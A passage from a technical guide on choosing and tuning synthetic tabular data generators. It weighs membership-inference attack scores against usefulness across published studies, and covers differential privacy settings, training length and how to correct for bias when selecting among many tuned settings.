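With a single column, pairing the values in sorted order gives the smallest average move. If the synthetic ages are 30, 40 and 50 and the real ones are 32, 41 and 56, the moves are 2, 1 and 6 years, so W is their average, 3. With several columns, the publisher first puts them on a common scale, and a program searches for the best pairing. Two samples of real records also differ from each other, so the distance between the training and holdout parts is a useful baseline.

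Scassola and colleagues measured fidelity with a detection score, the AUC of a classifier trained to distinguish synthetic records from real ones. A score of 0.5 is best and 1 is worst. This measure can be too strict to separate the generators. On the Adult census table, seven of eleven generators scored between 0.975 and 1, although their data differed greatly in usefulness for prediction.

Downstream prediction is a more practical test. The publisher trains one predictive model on the synthetic data and another of the same kind on real data, then tests both on real holdout records. The prediction loss is the score of the model trained on real data minus the score of the model trained on synthetic data. If the models predict readmission with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.82 respectively, the loss is 0.03. The test covers only the column being predicted, so a publisher should choose tasks that its users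 are likely to carry out.

Privacy and usefulness measures both need holdout data. If a generator copied every training row, its output would be at a Wasserstein distance of zero from the training data, so comparing the output with the training data would reward copying.

A generator can also leave out part of the population and still produce data that trains models to predict well. Fantino, Rondina and colleagues (2026) found this with TVAE on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants, in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data*. Models trained on TVAE's output predicted moderately well, but many of the real records had no close neighbours in it. To check coverage, they compared each training record's distance to the nearest synthetic row with its distance to the nearest holdout record. Privacy comparisons need this check because a generator that leaves out unusual people will tend to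 do well against attacks.

### Finding the frontier

The privacy-utility frontier consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. The table below lists Scassola and colleagues' results for the Adult dataset in order of privacy. Prediction loss is the drop in AUC when predicting a yes-or-no column.

| Generator | DOMIAS AUC | Prediction loss | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
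| TabDDPM | 0.500 | 0.025 | Yes |
| PrivBayes (ε = 10) | 0.504 | 0.297 | No |
| PATE-GAN | 0.507 | 0.060 | No |
| TVAE | 0.510 | 0.037 | No |
| CTGAN | 0.510 | 0.141 | No |
| ADS-GAN | 0.517 | 0.047 | No |
| ARF | 0.533 | 0.020 | Yes |
| Aindo | 0.542 | 0.016 | Yes |
| SynthPop | 0.595 | 0.014 | Yes |
| PrivBayes (ε = 1,000) | 0.595 | 0.080 | No |
| BayNet | 0.784 | 0.007 | Yes |

The frontier consists of each generator whose loss is lower than every loss above it in the table. TabDDPM is on the frontier because it comes first. The next five generators are excluded because they are all less useful than TabDDPM and no more private. ARF, which builds its data from random forests, leaks more than TabDDPM but has a lower loss, so it is also on the frontier.

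Few publishers would switch from TabDDPM to BayNet to lower the prediction loss by less than 0.02, because the switch also raises the attack's AUC from 0.500 to 0.784. A release with 57% of the training rows copied verbatim has the same AUC.

Suppose the publisher's limit is an AUC of 0.55. Aindo is the most useful generator below it, but with only four runs its 95% interval is about 0.528 to 0.556. ARF's interval, 0.522 to 0.544, is entirely below the limit, so ARF is the safer choice. The difference in usefulness between the two could easily be due to chance.

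The privacy and usefulness scores in the table come from different trained models. Scassola and colleagues measured privacy on generators trained on 1,000 records, but usefulness on generators trained on up to 10,000 (5,000 for CTGAN). Generators usually leak less and produce better data when trained on more records.

The mismatch probably explains TabDDPM's perfect privacy score. In the privacy test on Adult, only 0.5% of training records were nearer to a TabDDPM row than to a holdout record. If TabDDPM had imitated the population well, the figure would have been near 50%, roughly what it was on the other two tables. TabDDPM seems to have learned very little from 1,000 Adult records, so it had little to leak. Without TabDDPM, the frontier would also include PrivBayes at an ε of 10, PATE-GAN and TVAE.

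Aindo's place on the frontier needs independent confirmation as well, since the authors work for the company that makes it.

### When another attack changes the choice

On Adult, the choice of attack made little difference. ARF, Aindo, SynthPop and BayNet are also on the frontier when privacy is measured with the shadow-model attack on an outlier. On California Housing, switching to that attack reverses the order of some generators. Prediction loss here is the increase in root mean square prediction error when the model trains on synthetic data.

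| Generator | DOMIAS AUC | AUC of the attack on an outlier | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.506 | 0.866 | 0.731 |
| Aindo | 0.506 | 0.881 | 0.107 |
| PrivBayes (ε = 10) | 0.507 | 0.829 | 0.739 |
| PrivBayes (ε = 1,000) | 0.507 | 0.843 | 0.668 |
| ARF | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.156 |
| SynthPop | 0.566 | 0.855 | 0.091 |
| BayNet | 0.739 | 0.810 | 0.024 |

CTGAN is slightly safer than ARF according to DOMIAS, but the attack on the outlier exposes the target most of the time with CTGAN and hardly at all with ARF. The choice of measure also changes which generators are on the frontier between privacy and usefulness. With DOMIAS, the frontier contains Aindo, SynthPop and BayNet, and ARF is off it because Aindo is both safer and more useful. With the outlier attack, it contains only ARF and BayNet, and Aindo has the worst privacy score of the seven generators.

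The two attacks measure the risk to different people, so neither result is wrong. But the outlier result comes from a single record, and testing another outlier might change the generators' ranking. A publisher should draw one plot for average risk and another for the average risk to several vulnerable records, and set a limit on each risk. In this example, limits of 0.55 on average risk and 0.65 on outlier risk would leave only ARF.

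### Whether generators beat added noise

Adding noise to the real records is much simpler than training a generator, and researchers disagree about which gives better results.

Van Breugel and colleagues compared eight generators with a noise baseline on the California Housing dataset. They plotted the DOMIAS AUC against the Wasserstein distance to a holdout set, averaged over eight runs. The baseline sampled training records and added normally distributed noise at twelve strengths, so it formed a curve instead of a single point.

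Three generators, CTGAN, PATE-GAN and WGAN-GP, did worse than added noise. All three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces records and a second is trained to detect the fakes. The frontier consisted of the noise baseline, TVAE, PrivBayes and NFlow, a normalising flow used as a generator. So some generators beat noise, but noise was still the best option at some levels of risk.

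The test may have favoured the noise baseline, whose output consists of noisy copies of training records. In the simulation by Ward, Wang and Cheng described earlier, DOMIAS missed such copies when the noise was moderate. Scassola and colleagues also found that on noised Adult data, the shadow-model attack on an outlier scored higher than DOMIAS. With a stronger attack, the noise baseline might have dropped off the frontier.

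An earlier competition at NeurIPS 2020, a machine learning conference, was less favourable to generators. Van Breugel and colleagues report that its organisers found that adding noise to records usually gave a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than generating synthetic data. But none of the competing attacks did better than guessing on at least half of the datasets. The result is therefore weak evidence against generators, because lightly noised records look nearly as private as anything else when attacks perform that poorly, and they are naturally more useful than most synthetic data.

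Stadler and colleagues also concluded that synthetic data offer no better trade-off than traditional anonymisation, and that their effect on privacy is hard to predict. They compared synthetic data with k-anonymity, which coarsens or removes values until each record shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off* (Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the experiment and raised two main objections.

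First, the datasets without the target contained no comparable outliers, so an attacker could succeed by noticing that some unusual person was present, without distinguishing the target from other unusual people. When Sarmin and colleagues added such outliers, the attack's success dropped significantly. This is a good reason not to treat the original scores as the risk from an ordinary attacker, who faces a population with many unusual people.

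They also object that Stadler and colleagues tested k-anonymity only at k = 10, which gives a single point on the curve of privacy against usefulness. Sarmin and colleagues tried a range of settings on Texas hospital data and found that synthetic data gave the better trade-off. They used the k-anonymity program that Stadler and colleagues had supplied, so a better anonymisation program might still have outperformed synthetic data.

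Scassola and colleagues used a more careful kind of noise that preserves the distribution of each column. It converts a numeric value x to a position f(x) on the standard bell curve, mixes in a random draw e from the same curve, and converts the result back:

x′ = f⁻¹(√(1 − a) · f(x) + √a · e)

Here a runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (a completely random value). The method adds noise to each column separately, which weakens the relationships between columns. On the bell-curve scale, every correlation is multiplied by 1 − a. At a = 0.5, a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.3, which would damage most analyses.

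Some generators gave a better trade-off than this noise on more than one privacy measure. Aindo wrote both the noise program and one of the generators, but the result agrees with those of van Breugel and colleagues and Sarmin and colleagues. The current evidence suggests that only good generators beat simple noise. A publisher can check its own generator by plotting it against noise at several strengths. The generator isn't worth using if its data are no more useful than noised data at the same level of attack success.

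### Whether better data leak more

The *Synth-MIA* benchmark is the broadest test of how quality relates to leakage. These are the averages over its 48 tables for the most successful attack on each release, with every generator at its default settings:

| Generator | Highest AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| PATE-GAN (ε = 1) | 0.536 | 3.8% |
| NFlow | 0.538 | 3.7% |
| CTGAN | 0.544 | 3.9% |
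| ADS-GAN | 0.546 | 4.1% |
| TabDDPM | 0.548 | 3.9% |
| TVAE | 0.551 | 4.4% |
| ARF | 0.564 | 4.8% |
| TabSyn | 0.569 | 5.8% |
| RealTabFormer | 0.594 | 7.2% |

Taking the highest of many scores inflates all these figures, but it should inflate them by similar amounts. The differences between generators are therefore more informative than the figures themselves. RealTabFormer and TabSyn usually produced the best data, and they leaked the most. Ward and colleagues found the same tendency when they measured quality by downstream prediction and by two distances between distributions.

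The pattern holds on average across generators, but not every improvement in quality reduces privacy. For example, ARF leaked more than TabDDPM in this benchmark, while in Scassola and colleagues' tests, TabDDPM's output was harder to tell from real data than ARF's on all three tables. A publisher may therefore be able to find a generator that is better on both privacy and quality. The six safest generators are too close to rank, because their average AUCs span only 0.015 and each one's AUC varied by about 0.03 to 0.04 between runs and tables.

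Fantino and colleagues found a similar trade-off with four generators on three tables, using 30 splits of each. Mixup, which averages pairs of real records, produced the most useful data but also leaked the most, with an attack AUC of about 0.8 on a table of 1,000 German credit applicants. TVAE, CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+ (a refinement of CTGAN) all stayed below 0.6. Fantino and colleagues judged that CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+ offered the best balance.

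They call this level of resistance near-optimal and take it as support for leaving out differential privacy. That is too generous, because a publisher who copied nearly one training row in five would also get an AUC just under 0.6.

Their version of DOMIAS also had too little reference data. The reference set was a tenth the size of the training data, so on the credit table DOMIAS had to estimate a density over 21 columns from 80 records. They report that it did no better than simple distance attacks, and that raising the share to 30% made little difference. But 30% is still only 240 records, so the comparison is weak evidence of how DOMIAS would do with a proper reference set.

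### Why a differentially private generator can fail

PATE-GAN comes with a differential privacy guarantee, and in *Synth-MIA* it had the lowest average AUC. On some tables it still leaked heavily. Ward and colleagues averaged the results for the ten tables on which attacks did best:

| ε | Highest AUC | Members caught with no false positives | Limit on AUC set by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.628 | 19% | 0.731 |
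| 5 | 0.670 | 25% | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.668 | 25% | 0.99995 |

All three AUCs are below their limits, so they are consistent with the guarantee. Catching 19% of members with no false positives is harder to reconcile with an ε of 1. If δ is negligible, an attack that catches 19% of members must have an underlying false-positive rate of at least 0.19 / 2.72, or 7%. A test on 100 non-members would then have less than a 0.1% chance of finding no false positives. If replacing one record counts as two changes, the minimum rate falls to 2.6% and the chance rises to about 7%.

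A 7% chance is not remarkable after selecting the best of many attacks and then the worst ten of 48 tables. The result is therefore a reason to suspect a fault but does not prove one. Ward and colleagues did not investigate the cause, and several are possible.

A large ε could explain the leak at ε = 5 or 10, where the guarantee allows almost any attack to succeed. That explanation is less convincing at ε = 1. The scores also barely changed as ε rose from 1 to 10, although the noise should have become much weaker. This suggests that the leak may not depend on the noise at all.

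An implementation error could produce that pattern. A program can add the correct noise during training but break the guarantee before training starts, for example by reading each column's minimum and maximum from the real table. One person with an extreme income would then widen the range of the synthetic incomes, whatever the value of ε.

Scassola and colleagues' results for PrivBayes are consistent with such a leak. On Adult, where most columns are categorical, the attack on an outlier did little better than guessing at an ε of 10 but succeeded at 1,000. On California Housing, where every column is numeric, it succeeded about equally well at both values. They did not test whether column ranges were responsible, so this explanation is a guess.

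Stadler and colleagues had earlier reported apparent violations of the differential privacy guarantee in both PATE-GAN and PrivBayes, and suspected faulty implementations. Sarmin and colleagues attribute the violations to the experiment instead, because the datasets with and without the target came from different distributions. That explanation is incomplete, because the guarantee holds however unusual the target's record is. The difference in distribution can explain the violations without a fault in the generator only if the datasets also differed in other records.

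A publisher that relies on such a guarantee should take column ranges and category lists from public documentation, not from the table. It can then test the guarantee by running the single-target attack on a few outliers.

Complete protection is also easy to achieve if usefulness doesn't matter. In *When Tables Leak*, Ward and colleagues tested DP-2Stage, a differentially private language-model generator, at an ε of 10. Attacks on it had an average AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, but so did predictive models trained on its output.

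### Language models as generators

A large language model can generate table rows without training on the table. The publisher puts some real rows in the prompt and asks for more like them. This suits small tables, but the model can copy the real rows from the prompt.

In *Risk In Context*, Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 35 public tables, giving each generator only 32, 64 or 128 real rows. They used two language models from 2024, LLaMA 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, and TabPFN v2, a neural network pre-trained on tables. For comparison, they trained three ordinary generators and SMOTE, which creates records by interpolating between a real record and one of its nearest neighbours. The scores are for the most successful attack on each release.

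| Generator | Highest AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.580 | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.587 | 5.4% |
| TabDiff (a diffusion model) | 0.600 | 5.2% |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.620 | 6.0% |
| TVAE | 0.627 | 6.1% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.667 | 18.1% |
| SMOTE | 0.831 | 43.8% |

LLaMA 3.3 70B leaked much more than GPT-4o mini, so knowing that a generator is a language model is not enough to tell how risky it is. Generators that produced better data again tended to leak more. CTGAN and GPT-4o mini had the best trade-offs, with moderate quality and low leakage.

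Byun and colleagues also report that leakage fell as the number of rows grew. For GPT-4o mini, the average highest AUC dropped from 0.617 with 32 rows to 0.563 with 128. Chance could produce almost the same drop. If a test uses as many non-members as members, the highest AUC among 13 independent attacks that do no better than guessing will average about 0.62 with 32 of each and 0.56 with 128 of each. The attacks are not independent, so chance probably inflates the highest AUC by less than this, but these scores are still weak evidence that GPT-4o mini leaked anything. The scores for SMOTE and LLaMA 3.3 70B are well above what chance would produce.

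The attacks in this comparison treated each row as a point in space, so they could miss copied strings of digits. If a generator changes an income of 48,317 to 98,317, the two rows are far apart, but four of the five digits are the same. In *When Tables Leak*, Ward and colleagues ran their string attack on the same three pre-trained models in a similar set-up. On the 20 worst runs for each model, the attack averaged an AUC of 0.97 for both LLaMA 3.3 70B and TabPFN v2, but only 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. The perfect result described earlier was for TabPFN v2. In some runs of that kind, the distance and density attacks did no better than guessing.

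Such a leak can change which generator a publisher should choose. TabPFN v2 is slightly safer than TVAE by Byun and colleagues' scores. But the string attack shows that TabPFN v2 sometimes exposes every row it was given. The same attack never exceeded an AUC of 0.51 against TVAE on five larger tables.

Fine-tuned language models leaked less than prompted ones, but the same trade-off appeared. These are averages over the five tables:

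| Generator | AUC of the string attack | AUC of a predictive model trained on the output |
|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| RealTabFormer method with Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| RealTabFormer method with LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| TVAE | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| CTGAN | 0.49 | 0.85 |

RealTabFormer leaked the most, even though its training includes a check that synthetic rows are not too close to real ones. The check uses ordinary distance, so, like a distance attack, it can miss copied digits. TVAE's data were almost as useful for prediction as data from the two newer language models, and the string attack detected no leakage from TVAE.

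### Which rankings carry over to a new table

Scassola and colleagues tested the same eleven generators on three tables, so their averages show how well a ranking on one table predicts the ranking on another. These are the rank correlations:

| Tables compared | Order by DOMIAS AUC | Order by prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adult and California Housing | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Adult and UK census | 0.5 | 0.7 |
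| California Housing and UK census | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Usefulness rankings carried over across datasets much better than privacy rankings, partly because many of the DOMIAS scores are within 0.02 of one another, so chance can easily change their order. But some of the changes are far too large to be due to chance. BayNet had by far the highest DOMIAS AUC on Adult and California Housing (0.784 and 0.739) and produced the most useful data on both. On the UK census, its AUC was only 0.535, and six other generators produced more useful data.

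SynthPop was more consistent, ranking among the three most useful generators and the two with the highest DOMIAS AUC on every table. Methods that interpolate between real records also did badly on privacy wherever researchers tested them. Mixup leaked most on all three of Fantino and colleagues' tables, and SMOTE had by far the highest average leakage across Byun and colleagues' 35. A publisher can reasonably leave Mixup and SMOTE off its shortlist.

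CTGAN had low scores against average-case attacks in all of these studies, although it exposed the outlier on California Housing. The studies disagree more about its usefulness. Fantino and colleagues rated its balance between privacy and usefulness among the best, van Breugel and colleagues found it worse than added noise, and Scassola and colleagues ranked it last or second to last for prediction on every table. Fantino and colleagues had tuned its settings for usefulness, while van Breugel and colleagues used recommended settings. Scassola and colleagues gave it half as many training records as the other generators in the usefulness test. CTGAN's published rankings therefore depend partly on how well it was set up.

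## How to tune one generator's settings

A generator usually leaks more when it trains for longer, learns from fewer records or produces more synthetic rows. Longer training and larger models often stop improving the data while the leak keeps growing, so a publisher can often lower the attack score without making the data much less useful. The publisher should train the generator at several settings, discard those whose attack score might exceed a set limit, and choose the most useful of the rest. Chance affects which setting gets chosen, so the publisher then has to test that setting on records that weren't used to choose it.

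### Training length

In van Breugel and colleagues' tests on TVAE, the DOMIAS AUC rose with the number of passes over the training records.

*Privacy Potions for Production*, a white paper from the Vector Institute, reports tests of a diffusion model trained on bank transactions. The institute, which had earlier organised the MIDST contest, worked with teams from Accenture, EY, Hitachi Rail and Unilever. They changed one setting at a time and ran the contest's winning attack on each result. The attack columns show the share of members caught at a 10% false-positive rate, where guessing would catch 10%.

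| Training steps | White-box attack | Model-known attack | Error in category shares | Error in links between columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9.9% | 10.9% | 0.013 | 0.042 |
| 15,000 | 13.6% | 11.1% | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 50,000 | 26.0% | 11.3% | 0.0093 | 0.0041 |
| 100,000 | 37.3% | 15.3% | 0.0083 | 0.0052 |
| 200,000 | 42.5% | 20.0% | 0.0058 | 0.0036 |
| 300,000 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 0.0068 | 0.0042 |
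| 500,000 | 51.5% | 27.8% | 0.0072 | 0.0063 |

Stopping at 50,000 steps instead of 200,000 would make the model-known attack roughly as weak as guessing. The links between columns would be almost as accurate, and the category shares somewhat less accurate. Beyond 200,000 steps, the data got worse on both measures while the leak kept growing. Predictive models trained on the synthetic data came within 1% of those trained on real data at every training length, so a publisher whose users only need prediction could stop even earlier. If the publisher also plans to release the trained model, the white-box column applies, and even 50,000 steps is too many to be safe.

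Small differences in these figures mean little, because what appears to be the same default setting scored 20%, 24% and 25% against the model-known attack in different parts of the white paper. Stopping training early also does not guarantee privacy, since van den Burg and Williams found memorised records early in training.

### Training-set size and release size

Van Breugel and colleagues found that the AUC fell towards 0.5 as the training table grew. The Vector Institute varied both the training size and the number of synthetic rows that the attacker received:

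| Training records | As many synthetic rows | Ten times as many | One million rows | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 57% |
| 20,000 | 24% | 33% | 35% | 46% |
| 50,000 | 11% | 14% | 14% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 11% | 12% | 14% |

Part of the benefit of more training records comes from making fewer passes over each record, because the number of steps stayed the same. With the default batch of 4,096 records per step, 200,000 steps amount to about 41,000 passes over 20,000 records but 16,000 over 50,000. A training set of 20,000 records would reach 16,000 passes after 80,000 steps. Based on the earlier table, the white-box attack would then identify between 26% and 37% of members, compared with 19% for the training set of 50,000. More records therefore seem to help even when the number of passes is equal. Van Breugel and colleagues' result supports this,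 because they kept the number of passes at 2,000.

The white paper's results on how training size affects quality are mixed, although it concludes that more training data improve both privacy and quality. Increasing the training data from 5,000 to 100,000 records cut the error in category shares from 0.0089 to 0.0028, but it also lowered a measure of how much of the real population the synthetic data cover, from 0.61 to 0.34. The prediction results are hard to use, because the loss on numeric columns with 50,000 records is 11% in one table and 2.8% in another. A publisher with a fixed number of records can increase training size only by withholding fewer of them for tests. If its dataset is small, it should pay more attention to training length.

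Releasing more rows lets an attacker measure more accurately what the generator has memorised, even though the memorisation itself doesn't change. Take the earlier example of a small region where an overfitted generator puts an average of three synthetic rows in every 1,000 instead of one. In a release of 1,000 rows, an attacker who flags the region as overfitted whenever it has three or more rows will detect about 58% of overfitted regions and wrongly flag about 8% of the others. In a release of 10,000 rows, the expected counts are 30 with overfitting and 10 without, and a cut-off of 20 detects 98% of overfitted regions and wrongly flags 0.3% of the others.

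The extra rows are often of limited use. With 20,000 training records, releasing ten times as many synthetic rows improved coverage and the prediction of categories, but the loss in predicting numeric columns grew from 2.9% to 8.9%. A publisher should release only as many rows as its users need, even with differential privacy. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) explains that a model trained with differential privacy can produce any amount of data without weakening the guarantee. But a large ε permits a strong attack, and more rows can bring a real attacker closer to the limit set by ε.

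### Model size and batch size

With the smallest network that the Vector Institute tried, the model-known attack caught 13% of members, compared with 25% for both the default and the largest networks. The small network reproduced correlations better than the default and category shares slightly worse, so it would be a good choice for many releases. A distance check would have missed the difference in attack success, because the share of synthetic rows nearer to a training record than to any holdout record was 0.74 for both the small network and the default.

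Doubling the batch size from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the share of members caught from 19% to 25%. Longer training may explain the increase, because doubling the batch size also doubles the number of passes over the training data in the same number of steps. The white-box results fit this explanation. When the number of passes was equal, the attack caught similar shares of members, 33% after 200,000 steps with the smaller batch and 37% after 100,000 steps with the larger one.

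Differentially private training typically needs much larger batches, as well as a new learning rate and number of passes over the data (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data*). The advice to use small batches therefore doesn't apply to it. A publisher that adds privacy noise without changing the other settings is likely to get very poor data.

### The strength of a privacy penalty

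Some generators have a setting meant for privacy. ADS-GAN adds a penalty to GAN training that pushes synthetic records away from the training records, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Van Breugel and colleagues tried seven values of λ from 0.2 to 1.5 on California Housing. At the lowest values, ADS-GAN scored about the same as WGAN-GP, the generator it builds on. Raising λ lowered the DOMIAS AUC and at first also improved the data, because the penalty reduced overfitting. At higher values, the penalty distorted the data so much that quality fell sharply.

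Any penalty weaker than the one that gives the best quality is therefore a poor choice, since strengthening it would improve both privacy and quality. The publisher can find the penalty that gives the best quality and strengthen it only if the attack score is still too high.

### ε

Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, tested differentially private versions of CTGAN and TVAE on six public tables of 1,000 to 150,000 records. They used an ε of 1, 5 or 10, and also ran the same programs without noise. They measured usefulness as the balanced accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic data and tested on real data. These are the averages over the six tables for the private version of CTGAN:

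| | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of the classifier | 0.555 | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.637 |
| Success rate of the attack | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.494 | 0.488 |

Classifiers trained on real data had an average accuracy of 0.679. Raising ε from 1 to 5 recovered a third of the lost accuracy, and raising it from 5 to 10 gained nothing on average. On Adult, though, accuracy rose steadily from 0.68 to 0.78 as ε increased, while on a table of 1,000 German borrowers it stayed at about 0.50 for all three values. Zuo and colleagues kept the other training settings fixed, so retuning them for each ε might have given better data.

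At an ε of 5 or 10, the private version of TVAE produced almost no records of the rarer class on five of the six tables, a failure that an attack score would not reveal. On Adult, that class makes up 24% of the real records but at most 0.04% of the synthetic ones. In most of these cases, a classifier trained on the output did no better than guessing.

Attack success stayed flat as ε varied, with no sign that a smaller ε protected anyone. Zuo and colleagues conclude that attack success is not a reliable stand-in for the theoretical guarantee on financial data, but their attack was too weak to support much of a conclusion either way. It targeted an arbitrary record with a false label instead of an outlier, and it was trained on only ten pairs of shadow models. It usually gave the same answer for every dataset. A publisher that gets similarly flat results should suspect that the attack is too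 weak before deciding that noise is unnecessary.

Ponomareva and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same ε but different batch sizes, learning rates or training lengths can leak very different amounts in practice. Each combination of generator settings therefore needs its own attack test, even at the same ε.

### A tuning procedure

1. Divide the holdout records into a tuning half and a confirmation half, and do the same with an equal number of training records.
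2. Decide on the attacks, the settings to try and a ceiling for the AUC.
3. Train the generator at each setting and run the attacks on the tuning half.
4. Compute the upper end of the 95% interval for each AUC, and discard every setting for which it exceeds the ceiling.
5. Choose the most useful of the remaining settings.
6. Retrain the generator at that setting with a new random seed, and draw the dataset for release.
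7. Test this dataset on the confirmation half, against the same ceiling.

In this invented example, the tuning half has 500 members and 500 non-members, so the standard error is about 0.018. The ceiling is 0.55.

| Passes | Measured AUC | Upper limit | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.060 |
| 300 | 0.508 | 0.543 | 0.035 |
| 600 | 0.512 | 0.547 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.024 |
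| 2,000 | 0.561 | 0.596 | 0.022 |

The publisher chooses 600 passes. Training for 1,000 passes gives a measured AUC below 0.55, but the test is too small to rule out a true value above 0.55. With 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members, the margin would shrink from 0.035 to 0.018, and 1,000 passes would qualify. Larger tests therefore let a publisher use better settings.

Another approach is to combine privacy and usefulness into one number and have a program minimise it. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026) describes a method by Du and Li that adds a membership score, a query error and a Wasserstein distance with equal weights. The paper warns that the program may improve one of these measures at the expense of the others. A large gain in usefulness can then outweigh a leak that the publisher would not accept, which a ceiling on the membership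 score would prevent.

In *PEARL*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) set a ceiling on attack AUC for synthetic student records. They rejected any dataset that had an AUC above 0.55 or contained an exact copy of a real record, then checked the usefulness of the rest. Of 96 combinations of table, generator, ε and random seed, 45 exceeded the AUC limit and only 12 passed every check.

Meng and colleagues compared the measured AUC with the 0.55 ceiling without calculating a confidence interval. One of their tables had only 101 records. Even with a roughly equal split of members and non-members, an attack that guessed at random would exceed 0.55 on that table about one time in five. Such chance results may help explain why they trace the privacy failures mainly to low values of ε, which should leak least. They also checked the attack program by shuffling the membership labels, but accepted any average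 AUC within 0.10 of 0.5, which is twice the 0.05 margin they used to reject datasets.

### Why the winning score is too low

Suppose a publisher tries 20 settings that all have a true AUC of 0.56, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.018. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest measured AUC will therefore average

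0.56 − 1.87 × 0.018 = 0.526

This is 0.034 below the truth. With five settings the gap would be 0.021, and with 100 it would be 0.045.

If the publisher compares the measured AUC with a ceiling of 0.55, at least one of the 20 settings will almost certainly pass, although none should. If it compares the upper limit instead, the chance that any setting passes falls to about 11%. A setting that passes by luck then has less than a 1% chance of passing again on the confirmation half. The settings usually share the same test records, which makes the bias smaller.

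If the chosen setting fails the confirmation test, the publisher shouldn't test the next-best setting on the same records, because that starts another round of selection. The publisher can instead reserve enough records for two or three confirmation tests, or name a safer fallback setting in advance.

The usual standard error also leaves out differences between training runs. Zuo and colleagues' 72 attack scores had a standard deviation of 0.022, whereas chance in the test alone would give 0.016. One likely reason is that each score came from a single pair of test models. The lowest score, 0.412, came from ordinary CTGAN, which has no privacy protection, on a table of credit card customers. The private version scored 0.494 on that table at an ε of 1, so a publisher that picked the lowest score would have chosen the unprotected generator.

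### Tuning against the attack

Van Breugel and colleagues suggest using the DOMIAS score while training future generators, or afterwards to remove synthetic rows that look overfitted. Either could reduce real leaks. But once a publisher optimises a score, a low value may only mean that the generator has been tuned to evade the attack behind it.

A simple filter can create a new leak. Suppose a publisher deletes every synthetic row within some distance of a training record. No member then has a synthetic row that close, while perhaps 30% of non-members do. The nearest-neighbour attack now does worse than guessing, which the publisher might mistake for excellent privacy. An attacker who knows about the filter can treat the absence of a synthetic row within that distance as a sign of membership, which gives an AUC of 0.30 + 0.70/2, or 0.65. A filter that uses the training records also breaks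 any differential privacy guarantee, because the guarantee covers later processing only if that processing doesn't use the real data.

The best defence is to keep some attacks out of the tuning. A publisher that tunes with DOMIAS can save a classifier attack, a string attack and a shadow-model attack on a few outliers for the confirmation test. Meng and colleagues retested four of their settings with two stronger attacks, and none of their decisions changed. The result is mildly reassuring about their screening, but it doesn't show what would happen after tuning against the original attack, because they hadn't optimised the generators that way.

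A shadow-model attack can also mislead if the publisher builds it once and uses it at every setting. When the Vector Institute attacked its default generator, it identified 25% of members using shadow models with matching settings, but only 11% using shadow models trained for just 5,000 steps and 13% using ones with the smallest network. A setting can therefore look safe just because the attack was built for a different one. Rebuilding the attack for each setting need not take much computing, since the attack identified 24% of members with a single shadow model and 27% with 50.

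### The privacy cost of tuning

When a publisher compares settings on private data, its choice can reveal information about that data. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, give a small example with a classifier trained on 40 points. One setting controlled how heavily training penalised errors. With eight outliers added, the best value was about 8, but without them, raising the setting only reduced accuracy. Anyone who saw the chosen value could tell whether the outliers were in the data.

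*Revisiting Hyperparameter Tuning with Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that researchers typically try many settings and report only the ε of the best run, which ignores the privacy loss from the other runs. In the worst case, these losses add up. If a publisher tries 20 settings at an ε of 1 each and releases the best result, the whole process may only satisfy an ε of 20. Papernot and Steinke show that no better general limit exists for a fixed number of runs.

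They also show that making the number of runs random works much better. The publisher draws a random number K, trains the generator K times, each with a randomly chosen setting, and releases only the best result. If δ is zero, the total privacy loss is 3ε when K follows a geometric distribution and 2ε when it follows a logarithmic one, regardless of the average number of runs. The drawback is that the search may be very short. With a logarithmic distribution that averages about 21 runs, the publisher will try only one setting about a fifth of the time.

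This method doesn't fully cover tuning by attack score. It assumes that the publisher either judges each run on held-out records or counts the judging as additional privacy loss. A membership inference test has to score the training records themselves, so the publisher would have to count that additional loss.

Choosing settings on private data probably leaks little. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) argues that settings reveal less than a model's parameters do. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) finds it plausible that releasing only the best run leaks much less than the general limits imply, though it also constructs a case in which such a limit is almost exact. A publisher that advertises an ε still has to state what it covers. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) recommends tuning on similar public data, or using default settings if no such data exist.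 A publisher that tunes on private data should report the guarantee for the final training run and, ideally, a weaker one that includes the tuning.

### Choosing ε by convention or from an attack target

Ponomareva and colleagues describe the usual convention, in which an ε of up to 1 is a strong guarantee, up to 10 is reasonable, and above 10 the guarantee means little by itself. They advise publishers to aim for the lowest of these ranges that still gives useful data. The convention is easy to follow, but a hospital can't tell from it what could happen to a patient.

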